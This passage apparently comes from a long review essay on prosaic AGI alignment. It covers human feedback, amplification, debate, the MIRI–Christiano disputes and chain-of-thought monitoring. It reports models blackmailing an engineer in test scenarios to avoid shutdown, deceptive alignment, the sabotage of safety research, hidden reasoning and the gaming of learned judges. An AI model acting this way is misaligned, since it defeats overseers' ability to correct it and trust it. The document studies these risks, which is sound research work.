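Nobody in 2016 knew what an AGI would look like, so much of the early work might have been wasted. Christiano put a limit on this waste. Suppose that the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as the large-scale architecture of the AGI, and that the likeliest option has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that option has a chance *p* of doing something useful. If she knew the detail in advance, the chance would be 1. Knowing it would therefore speed up her research by a factor of at most

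1/*p*.

If the most likely option has a probability of one quarter, knowing the detail would make the researcher at most four times faster, so an hour of early work is worth at least 15 minutes of informed work on average. The speedup is smaller if some of the work is useful whatever the detail turns out to be. If half the work is useful regardless, the expected useful share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and knowing the detail would make her only 1.6 times faster.

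A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked whether *p* should be the probability of the *least* likely option. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, and an option with a 5% chance turns out to be right, only 5% of their effort was useful. Knowing the right option in advance would have made them 20 times faster. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the next unit of effort, which should go to the most likely option. He agreed that an unlucky researcher might achieve radically less than the average. If *p* is one quarter, for example, the researcher's work is useless three times out of four.

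The commenter then pointed out that a group can divide its effort among several options. If there are four equally likely options, four teams of equal size can take one each, and a quarter of their work is certain to be useful. Putting everyone on one option gives the same average but risks wasting everything. When the options are unequal, spreading out lowers the average. If one has a probability of 1/4 and fifteen others have 1/20 each, dividing the effort in proportion puts only 10% of it in the right place on average, compared with 25% for putting everyone on the likeliest option. Spreading out may still be worthwhile, because a tenth team on the likeliest option probably adds less than a first team on another.

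The bound is reassuring only if researchers can list the options and one of them is reasonably likely. The prosaic assumption meets this condition because prosaic AGI involves no unknown unknowns. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has described, the right option isn't on the list, and 1/*p* could be enormous.

### Approval and human feedback

Other researchers were also turning to machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, appeared five months before his post and listed five practical problems about accidents in machine-learning systems, such as how to avoid harmful side effects. In MIRI's machine-learning agenda, Taylor (2016) required that any solution still work on systems much more capable than existing ones. A method that would fail once the system discovered some fact or thought of some strategy was not good enough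 in the long term.

Christiano had already proposed one kind of system that might meet this standard, the approval-directed agent. For each available action, the agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate it if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Mistakes in this design should be fairly harmless. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless assistant, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its overseer.

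Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, Arthur waits.

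An approval-directed agent needs a system that can learn from examples what a person would approve of. Christiano initially doubted that a blind search for capable systems would give developers enough control to produce such an agent. He later changed his mind and aimed the idea at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which moved his agenda towards the prosaic assumption.

Steven Byrnes returned to this idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). An agent that tries to earn a high rating in the future may deceive or brainwash the person who gives it. An approval-directed agent instead judges a plan by what its overseer would think of it now, and the overseer presumably wouldn't approve of being brainwashed. Byrnes compares this to someone who won't trick a person he admires because he can imagine how that person would feel about it. But Byrnes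 sees two difficulties. People can't inspect billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may be wrong. The substitute also can't judge ideas that the overseer doesn't understand.

Human feedback was a practical way to build the substitute. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour to train the network that learned the reward. Most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks took between 15 minutes and five hours of their time to teach, and teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour. People compared clips throughout training, so they could correct the reward network when the agent found a way to exploit it.

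The method relies on RL, the part of the 2016 recipe that worried Christiano most. Any suitable RL algorithm can use the learned reward, so researchers don't have to start again when a better algorithm appears. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a DeepMind research agenda on this separation between learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The paper noted that most of the approach didn't inherently need deep neural networks and could use another kind of large-scale learner instead.

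Leike and colleagues' agenda assumes that a system can learn what its users intend accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They propose asking for an explanation too, which is usually easier to check than to write.

For work too complex for people to judge alone, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge the next agent. For example, someone who can't judge a long research report could use one assistant to check its calculations and another to check whether its sources support it. She can train both assistants with ordinary feedback, because each does a job she can judge.

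### Amplification and debate

Christiano's own method for extending human judgement was iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a model to answer questions through four processes that ran at the same time:

1. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, puts them to copies of the current model, and combines the answers.
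2. Another model learns to imitate the person's part, so that the person doesn't have to do it millions of times.
3. The imitator and the copies answer many more questions in the same way.
4. The main model learns to give these answers directly, and its improved copies go back into the first process.

At first the model's answers are useless and the person does all the work. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If each question splits into three and the process works for ten levels, the model approximates a hierarchy with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 people at the bottom.

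In the experiments, a short program took the person's place. In one of the five tasks, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after many shuffles. A question about eight shuffles can be split into two successive questions about four. The model learned the five tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that this doesn't show whether people can split up messy real problems.

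Amplification relies on a neural network being able to imitate almost any behaviour if it has enough examples, and on anyone being able to copy the trained network. Developers don't need to know how the network works inside. Byrnes thinks amplification would never produce systems powerful enough to matter much, so he wants to keep approval-directed agents but drop amplification.

Debate relies on a different prosaic technique, self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero had become superhuman at Go this way. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar game for answering questions:

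1. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's.
3. A person decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the debate. The hope is that agents will learn to answer honestly, because a dishonest answer would lose the debate. This depends on the proposal's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

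A counting problem shows why even a weak judge might be enough. Suppose one agent, Alice, says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong but the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. The other agent, Bob, points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge has to check whether it is prime. Bob can win only if Alice's original answer was false.

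Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. It covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They called this an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxed the requirement for perfect debaters by describing debates in which the agent arguing for the right answer does better on average even when its computation is limited.

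Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The experiment tested the game, but not whether people can follow arguments beyond their own ability. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when language models were trained to debate copies of themselves. Researchers are still working out the theory. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026) formally analyses how superintelligent agents would behave in such a game, which the 2018 proposal didn't do formally.

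### Eleven proposals

By May 2020 there were enough proposals to compare systematically. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considered only proposals for building advanced AI within the current machine-learning paradigm. He left out the search for a fundamentally different kind of AI and attempts to stop development through international agreement. Eight of the 11 proposals were versions of amplification, debate or reward modelling. He asked four questions about each:

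- **Outer alignment:** If the model really tried to achieve the objective used in training, would people like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** Will training produce a model that tries to achieve that objective and not some other one?
- **Training competitiveness:** Can a developer with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** Will the finished system be able to do the jobs people want AGI for?

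For amplification, the outer alignment question is whether an enormous hierarchy of people consulting one another would behave well. The method would not be competitive in performance if important discoveries need flashes of intuition that such a hierarchy can't reproduce. For inner alignment, Hubinger considered having a person regularly inspect the model with help from an earlier version of it, but he warned that a deceptive model might learn to evade these inspections. The two questions about competitiveness follow from Christiano's worry about defectors, because developers have a reason to skimp on safety if the safe method is slow or weak.

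Hubinger's comparison is a reasonable starting point for prosaic AGI alignment as a recognisable field, because researchers could now disagree about every proposal and still share a problem and a list of questions. He worked at MIRI, where many researchers doubted that any such proposal could succeed, so joining the field didn't require optimism about it. He thought earlier work had concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. The early agendas fit that description, since they were mostly ways of producing a better training signal.

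### DeepMind's plan for any time

More than eight years after Christiano's post, Shah and colleagues used much of the same reasoning in Google DeepMind's safety plan. They were highly uncertain when powerful AI would arrive but found 2030 plausible, so they wanted an "anytime" approach that developers could put into place quickly whenever they needed it. They therefore favoured methods that fit easily into how companies already train models. Other approaches might eventually offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

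Safety researchers expected AI to keep relying on learning and search, and they chose what to research on that basis. Both need some way to tell good actions from bad ones, and it has to keep working when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. Researchers generally use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of judging AI outputs that people can't reliably judge unaided, though Shah and colleagues call it "amplified oversight". Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are all attempts at this.

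Even perfect oversight would leave two problems. It covers only the situations that come up in training, so the plan adds robust training, which looks for cases where the model fails and trains on them. Oversight also takes a lot of resources, so a less demanding monitor screens everything the deployed model does and passes on only the most suspicious parts. If a model takes a million actions a day and the monitor flags one in a thousand, only 1,000 actions need full oversight.

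Shah and colleagues had a more modest target than Christiano. They planned for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks and left superintelligence for later, expecting aligned systems to help align their successors. This approach depends on capabilities growing without sudden jumps as computation and research effort increase, so that researchers can test their methods at each stage. In case alignment failed, they also planned to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. If AI progress stalled, much of the research would become less relevant, but the danger it was meant to prevent would also be less pressing.

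### Which premises have held up?

The chance of prosaic AGI now looks much higher than 10%. The systems of 2026 use most of Christiano's original recipe, with pretraining on text as a large addition, and it isn't clear that closing the remaining gaps will take a fundamentally new idea. But nobody has built an AGI yet, and his window of 10 to 20 years began only last month. He was still fairly cautious about dates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, where he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

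The tenfold value of early work is a guess that nobody can test directly. The 15 years end in 2031, and Hassabis and Amodei both now think AGI is likely before then, so Christiano may have been right to concentrate on the early case. But he didn't account for the possibility that safety work could bring AGI closer. Training from human feedback also makes models more useful, and Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether he regretted inventing it. If it did bring AGI closer, it used up some of the time that the early start was meant to gain. Nobody yet knows how well the work carries over to other kinds of AGI, since none exists.

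Work on learning from human feedback is the best evidence that researchers could start at once. The first version appeared seven months after the post and used Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later applied the same basic method to language models, and Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). Amplification and debate benefited less from the early start. Researchers could work out the theory, but they had to test it on shuffled lists and handwritten digits. Christiano and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that imitating the person in a realistic task might take a high-quality language model, which didn't exist yet.

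The claim that building AI wouldn't teach people how to align it has therefore held up only in part. Language models gave researchers systems that could take instructions in words, argue with each other and help check other models' work. Shah and colleagues deferred some risks partly because safety measures are "much easier to design" once people know how the dangerous capabilities will arise. At least for those risks, that is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that the missing details mattered little. But the problem he cared about most remains unsolved after ten years of rapid progress. Models still learn to exploit learned judges, as R1 did, and nobody has shown how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge.

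## Can prosaic AGI be aligned without a theory of intelligence?

Several MIRI researchers doubted that better training methods would ever solve the problem of supervising prosaic AGI. Christiano wrote in 2016 that they thought the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that we would be in deep trouble if developers built AGI before then.

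The objection starts from the fact that gradient descent finds parameters that score well, regardless of why they do. Two networks could behave identically on every training problem while one tries to help its users and the other tries to earn reward. Christiano accepts this much, and agrees that training for reward need not produce a system that wants reward. A developer who found a system by search, rather than designing its reasoning, can't look up what it is trying to do and can only watch how it behaves. The two networks might not act differently until they are powerful enough to have new options.

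Nate Soares of MIRI thinks a system's alignment is likely to break just as it becomes generally capable, because he expects capabilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

MIRI's position is less absolute than people often make it sound. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody works on the challenges he considers central, such as aiming an AGI at any chosen goal at all. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* admitted to arguing mostly with a "stereotyped caricature", because people at MIRI didn't say much about their views.

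### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Yudkowsky gave a specific version of the objection in March 2018, in a long critique of amplification, Christiano's proposal for answering hard questions by splitting them up. Christiano replied point by point.

Yudkowsky first objected to the inference that a system shares the good intentions of the people who make it up. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Yudkowsky argued that if the room can understand Chinese when the man doesn't, the man can't make sure it orders the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of decent people could run a program that none of them understands, and their decency would have no effect on what the program does.

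He asked Christiano to imagine workers who begin the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and are then replaced by fresh copies. He asked whether they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, and, if so, whether anyone in the system would understand it well enough to notice that it was being used for harm.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. In his view, the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

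That reply supplies the missing premise, but it requires someone to be able to tell whether a step has added harmful optimisation. The evidence on dividing up work is also thin. Christiano's 2018 experiments used tasks that were already known to split in a particular way. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result divided up a very deep problem, but each could already do advanced mathematics, so their success doesn't show what weak workers can do together.

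### Getting only what you asked for

Yudkowsky's second challenge was about hidden side effects. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training can directly reward solving the cube, but nobody can write a simple score for having no side effects.

A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have that person's properties and no others. But Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that played Go exactly like a particular master would be harder to build than one that beat him. Developers would therefore need an extremely powerful AI, and would have to trust it, before they could start using their alignment method.

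He also estimated the cost of catching a dishonest imitator. Suppose that a simulated organisation exchanges 10¹⁵ messages, and that 10⁹ false ones would be enough to corrupt its work. A dishonest predictor then has to give false messages a probability of only ε = 10⁻⁶. This makes its predictions of real messages very slightly worse, and after *n* comparisons with real people its odds against an honest predictor fall by a factor of

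(1 − ε)^*n* ≈ e^(−ε*n*).

A million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and reducing them by a factor of 1,000 takes about 7 million comparisons. One version of the scheme began with a million predictors, some of which would be lucky, so Yudkowsky put the total at 14 million comparisons. Each comparison takes a person a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce this to a few comparisons per bad predictor, and he had already lost faith in that scheme for other reasons. More importantly, he agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped to give a smarter overseer access to the weaker system's thinking, so that the overseer could recognise harmful side effects. He also hoped to search for the situations in which the system was most likely to behave badly. Christiano wrote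 that if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

This is probably Yudkowsky's best challenge, because both men accepted that it had to be met and neither had a method for meeting it. It also doesn't depend on the details of amplification, since any developer who trains a system on results faces it.

### Would a theory solve the problem?

Yudkowsky didn't claim MIRI had a better answer. He couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. MIRI's researchers were studying questions such as how an agent should make decisions and how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out. Christiano thought this work put off the main difficulties, since a developer who knew the answers would still have to keep a large trained network from doing harm.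 He thought the research would help directly only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap.

Opaque networks could therefore be dangerous, as MIRI argues, even if a theory of intelligence is not the remedy MIRI takes it to be. To help, a theory would have to guide the construction of a different kind of AI or help people interpret the networks they already have.

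Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a particular network do, without a general theory of intelligence. Their most ambitious goal was a complete account of a network's mechanisms, which might have let people check its aims directly. Two leading teams have moved away from that goal and now concentrate on practical safety problems. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's followed a year later, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. They haven't shown that a full account is impossible, but developers shouldn't expect to have one soon.

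### Nobody has proved it impossible

Christiano's general answer to MIRI was that nobody should be confident that prosaic AGI can't be aligned. Showing that it can't would require ruling out every method anyone might invent, much as showing that a computer system can't be hacked would require ruling out every possible attack. He thought the existing arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do that.

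This is a good answer to someone who is certain of failure, but the difficulty of proving a claim is weak evidence about whether it is true. Nobody can prove that there won't be a cure for Alzheimer's disease next year, but it would still be foolish to plan on one. The comparison with hacking also weakens Christiano's argument, because "this AGI is safe" is itself a universal claim that has to hold in every situation the system will meet.

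Having many possible methods is less reassuring if they share a weakness. Suppose there are ten methods, each with a 5% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Now suppose that all ten depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and that each method has a 25% chance of success if the assumption holds. Each method still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or 19%. Many actual proposals do share an assumption. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all need people to recognise bad work with help from AI systems.

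Christiano was right that strong evidence that prosaic AGI can't feasibly be aligned would be valuable, because it could persuade developers to coordinate, but convincing evidence may never emerge. Ten years of failed attempts could just mean that the problem is hard. Any delay might also be too short. In December 2022 Christiano guessed that concern about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case that ended badly. If safe AGI requires a new theory of intelligence, two years is unlikely to be enough to find one.

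### Can the supervisor keep up?

Those guesses come from an online discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought alignment was hard partly because researchers get so little feedback. Alignment's central concepts are abstract, people can't agree on them, and a method that works in the laboratory may fail outside it.

Christiano was more hopeful. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, and measure whether a remedy worked. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. If that problem was going to arise, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it beforehand.

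Alfour described a way supervision could fail. One AI makes plans, and another, the supervisor, helps people judge them. The supervisor is reliable for plans that reach a day ahead. Then the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm appears much later, and the supervisor approves it.

Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this. In the design they were discussing, the planner and the supervisor were parts of one network and learned from the same data, so whatever taught the planner to look further ahead should also have improved the supervisor. Alfour never identified a mechanism that would help only the planner. But Christiano admitted the planner might have implicit knowledge that the supervisor didn't use in its answers, and said this was the problem he was working on.

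Alfour and Christiano disagreed most about what happens when an AI becomes part of a larger system of tools and other AIs. Alfour feared that the system might pursue something no part of it intended. Christiano agreed that human feedback and interpretability wouldn't help much with this, but he expected aligned AIs to be better than people at dealing with it by the time it became severe. This risk deserves more attention than it got in 2022, now that thousands of agents are working on one problem.

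### Have we met the hard part yet?

By 2025, developers had language models that mostly behaved well, and the debate turned to what that good behavior meant. Hubinger (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried. He had moved from MIRI to Anthropic and had spent years studying how training can go wrong.

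His reason was that the models hadn't yet tested the difficult cases. People could still read what a model had done and judge it, so they had reliable examples to learn from. They would lose these once a model's work became too complex to judge. Models had also misbehaved for reasons their developers never intended, but usually in obvious ways, sometimes writing out their bad intentions. Early in 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three causes:

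| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone creates a misaligned system | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| RL brings out a misaligned character that the model learned in pretraining | 10–15% | Already seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| RL on long tasks in the world creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered, and the most worrying |

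In a rough sketch of the last cause, a developer trains a model to run a business for years, and the training rewards it for gathering money and influence. With enough training, the model becomes a coherent agent with long-term goals. If those goals differ from the developer's, the model has a reason to appear aligned so that training doesn't change its goals. Its behaviour then earns full reward, so further training gets no signal to correct them.

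One commenter replied that each aligned model could help align the next, which would be only slightly smarter, and that developers could learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The commenter cited an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. Hubinger agreed that using models to align their successors was the main hope. But he thought that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, and that the gap between successive models was growing.

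Another commenter disputed that the gap was growing, noting that AI had improved by about the same number of points each year on an index that combines many benchmarks. Hubinger pointed out that the length of tasks models could complete and AI revenue had both grown exponentially. None of these figures measures how much of the new model's bad work the old one can catch, which is the gap that matters for supervision. Researchers could measure part of that directly by planting faults in the new model's work, but this test would leave out any faults too subtle for people to invent.

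A harsher critic objected to Hubinger's remark that he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus over a typical person if each could fully think through its values. The critic thought Anthropic had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to giving Claude humane values. In this view, a model can play a kind character very well while its underlying preferences differ from the character's. Better behaviour in ordinary tests can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the model to do well in them.

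### How far alignment training carries over

Recent experiments test whether training in one situation improves behaviour in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that, in unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs from fiction and other text.

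Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained why the AI had behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this training text, 85 million tokens in all, it fell to about 1%.

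The researchers then trained the model on quite different data, chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In these chats the AI itself has no temptation to resist and no tools to misuse. Three million tokens of them worked as well as the 85 million. The result depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave). Without that step, the rate was 19%.

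The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audit, which is dangerous because the better score hides the remaining misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later RL.

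These results count against the idea that developers can only suppress the particular failures they have seen. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given identical alignment training could come out with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how an AI should behave. Developers can use this effect to shape a model, but it is also a reason for caution, because it confirms that good examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them.

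On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings. Some training generalises very well, but researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out which training does. A good theory of how training generalises would let them predict this, and would be a much smaller achievement than a theory of intelligence.

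### From present models to stronger ones

Experiments on current models can show that an alignment method fails, and a method that can't control a weak system is unlikely to control a strong one. Experiments can also show that some kinds of success are possible. For example, developers have already made useful, fairly well-behaved systems without a theory of intelligence, so alignment can make some progress without one.

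Good results are much weaker evidence about the future. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, that is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million similar situations. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the situations the model will face. The limit fails if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it, or if greater ability gives it options that no test included.

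Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Other evidence on scaling covers only a modest increase in model size. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop remedies for ten kinds of failure, and the best remedies still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced human researchers.

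That success raises the hope that automated researchers could also work out how to align a superintelligence. *Alignment is not solved* argues that a human-level automated researcher could do this if people could. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. No such benchmark exists for supervising a system smarter than its judges, so people would have to decide whether to believe the automated researcher's answer.

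Christiano's reply to the problem of hidden side effects depended on an overseer that could see how a system was thinking. For a while, overseers could partly do this by reading the system's written reasoning, but this is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so researchers now need tools for examining the network itself.

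Hubinger proposes building small, deliberately misaligned models that reproduce the hard cases, including an agent that hides its goals after long training in the world. Researchers would know what is wrong with each model, so they could test whether a method finds and removes the problem, and whether it works less well as the models become more capable. But these models would all be too weak to do irreversible harm. Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin* would still apply to the first model capable of it, because a failure with that model would be fatal.

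## What happens to safety work if a new insight arrives?

A safety method that works on today's models could fail because later models are more capable, or because they work differently. Shah and colleagues considered the second possibility in Google DeepMind's safety plan. They assume that the current paradigm will continue. That assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI could do severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one.

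A new paradigm would be worse than a stall, because the danger would remain but many of the safety plans would no longer fit. Suppose DeepMind's plan cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 2%. In a stall, the risk might be 1% with or without the plan, so DeepMind would have wasted some research. If a new kind of system arrives and the plan doesn't work on it, the risk goes back up to 10%. It could go higher if developers keep trusting safeguards that no longer protect them.

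Because DeepMind defers some risks, a new paradigm would also leave it little time to prepare. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. A team planning on that timescale would need to prepare for a paradigm shift in 2028 but could ignore one in 2040.

### Why a takeover looks unlikely soon

Shah and colleagues gave three reasons to expect the current paradigm to last. The first is that companies have invested heavily in it. The cost of training a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or roughly 1,100-fold overall. The chips and data centres bought with this money would probably run a very different kind of system less efficiently. Engineers have also trained for the current methods. Coursera, an online education company, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023.

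Companies also have little reason to switch while the current methods keep improving. An unproven alternative is riskier, takes longer to pay off, and could make their existing equipment less valuable. Shah and colleagues acknowledged, however, that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive. Their last reason was that they knew of no rival close to being competitive, even at an early stage. They didn't consider this decisive, because science has had many paradigm shifts and nobody knows everything that researchers are trying.

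These are good reasons to doubt that developers will soon abandon neural networks for something that needs different chips and skills. They are much weaker reasons to doubt a change that runs on the same chips and that the same engineers can add to the next training run. The transformer was such a change, and it displaced recurrent networks within a few years. A safety method that relies on the feature being changed can fail even if the paradigm, as DeepMind defines it, continues.

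### What each method depends on

The table runs from the method with the broadest requirements to the one with the narrowest.

| Safety method | What it depends on | Change that would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the tools, files and networks a system can use | Any system, learned or not, that acts through channels its developer controls | Dangerous abilities that anyone can assemble from common components |
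| Learning a reward from human judgements | Any learned system that training can steer with a score | Hand-written rules, or the emulation of a person's brain |
| Probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a network | Neural networks, in practice those trained by gradient descent | An AGI that isn't a neural network |
| Training on documents about how an AI should behave | Language models | A network trained by RL from the start, without human text |
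| Reading a model's reasoning | Models that reason in readable text | A design that can reason at length without writing |

Some changes would damage a method without making it unusable. A new architecture, for example, would make existing probes useless, but developers could train new ones. Debate is harder to classify than the methods in the table. In principle it needs only a system that developers can train by rewarding it for winning, but people have to follow the arguments, so in practice the system must also be good with language.

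Training on documents works on language models because they have already learned from human text what an honest or helpful character is like. An AGI trained by RL alone, as in Christiano's 2016 recipe, would lack this knowledge, so a safety team that relied on the method could find it useless.

Most of these methods also assume that the model stays much as it was when its developers trained and tested it. Shah and colleagues warned that a model that can learn a great deal from its context might change its abilities and behaviour drastically, which could invalidate any safety measure based on training. They left this problem for later, partly because AI was weak at such learning. They cited Chollet's ARC puzzles as evidence, although o3 had done well on them four months earlier.

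Continual learning would bring the problem back, even if developers achieved it by extending known methods. A model that passed its safety tests in January could be quite different by June. Limits on its tools and network access would still work, but the January results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves.

### Readable reasoning

The last method in the table best shows how much safety work can depend on one design feature. In 2016, when memory networks stored grids of numbers, people had little reason to expect capable systems to write out their plans in English. In mid-2023, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident about scaling up reasoning models. OpenAI wanted these models because they were more capable, and the safety benefit was a by-product.

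Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. It is useful for safety because the same action can have very different causes. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing up disk space or hiding a mistake, and its reasoning may reveal which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one AI model now typically checks another's actions and reasoning.

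**Why the reasoning is informative.** A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has *L* layers, it can do only about *L* steps of computation in a row before it has to choose a token. By writing *T* tokens and reading them back, it can do up to

*L* × *T*

steps in a row. With 100 layers and 8,793 tokens, that comes to almost 880,000 steps, but no stretch of more than about 100 goes by without passing through a written token. A problem that needs thousands of consecutive steps therefore forces the model to put some of its working on the page. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call this the necessity argument. Their team at Google DeepMind measures how far it applies to a given architecture by the "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of computation that can happen out of sight.

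The argument shows only that the information has to be somewhere in the text. People can understand the text because of pretraining. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that a model trained to predict human writing can be expected to use words with their human meanings. Reading a model's reasoning therefore depends on two separate features, a limit on hidden computation and a tendency to write in ordinary language.

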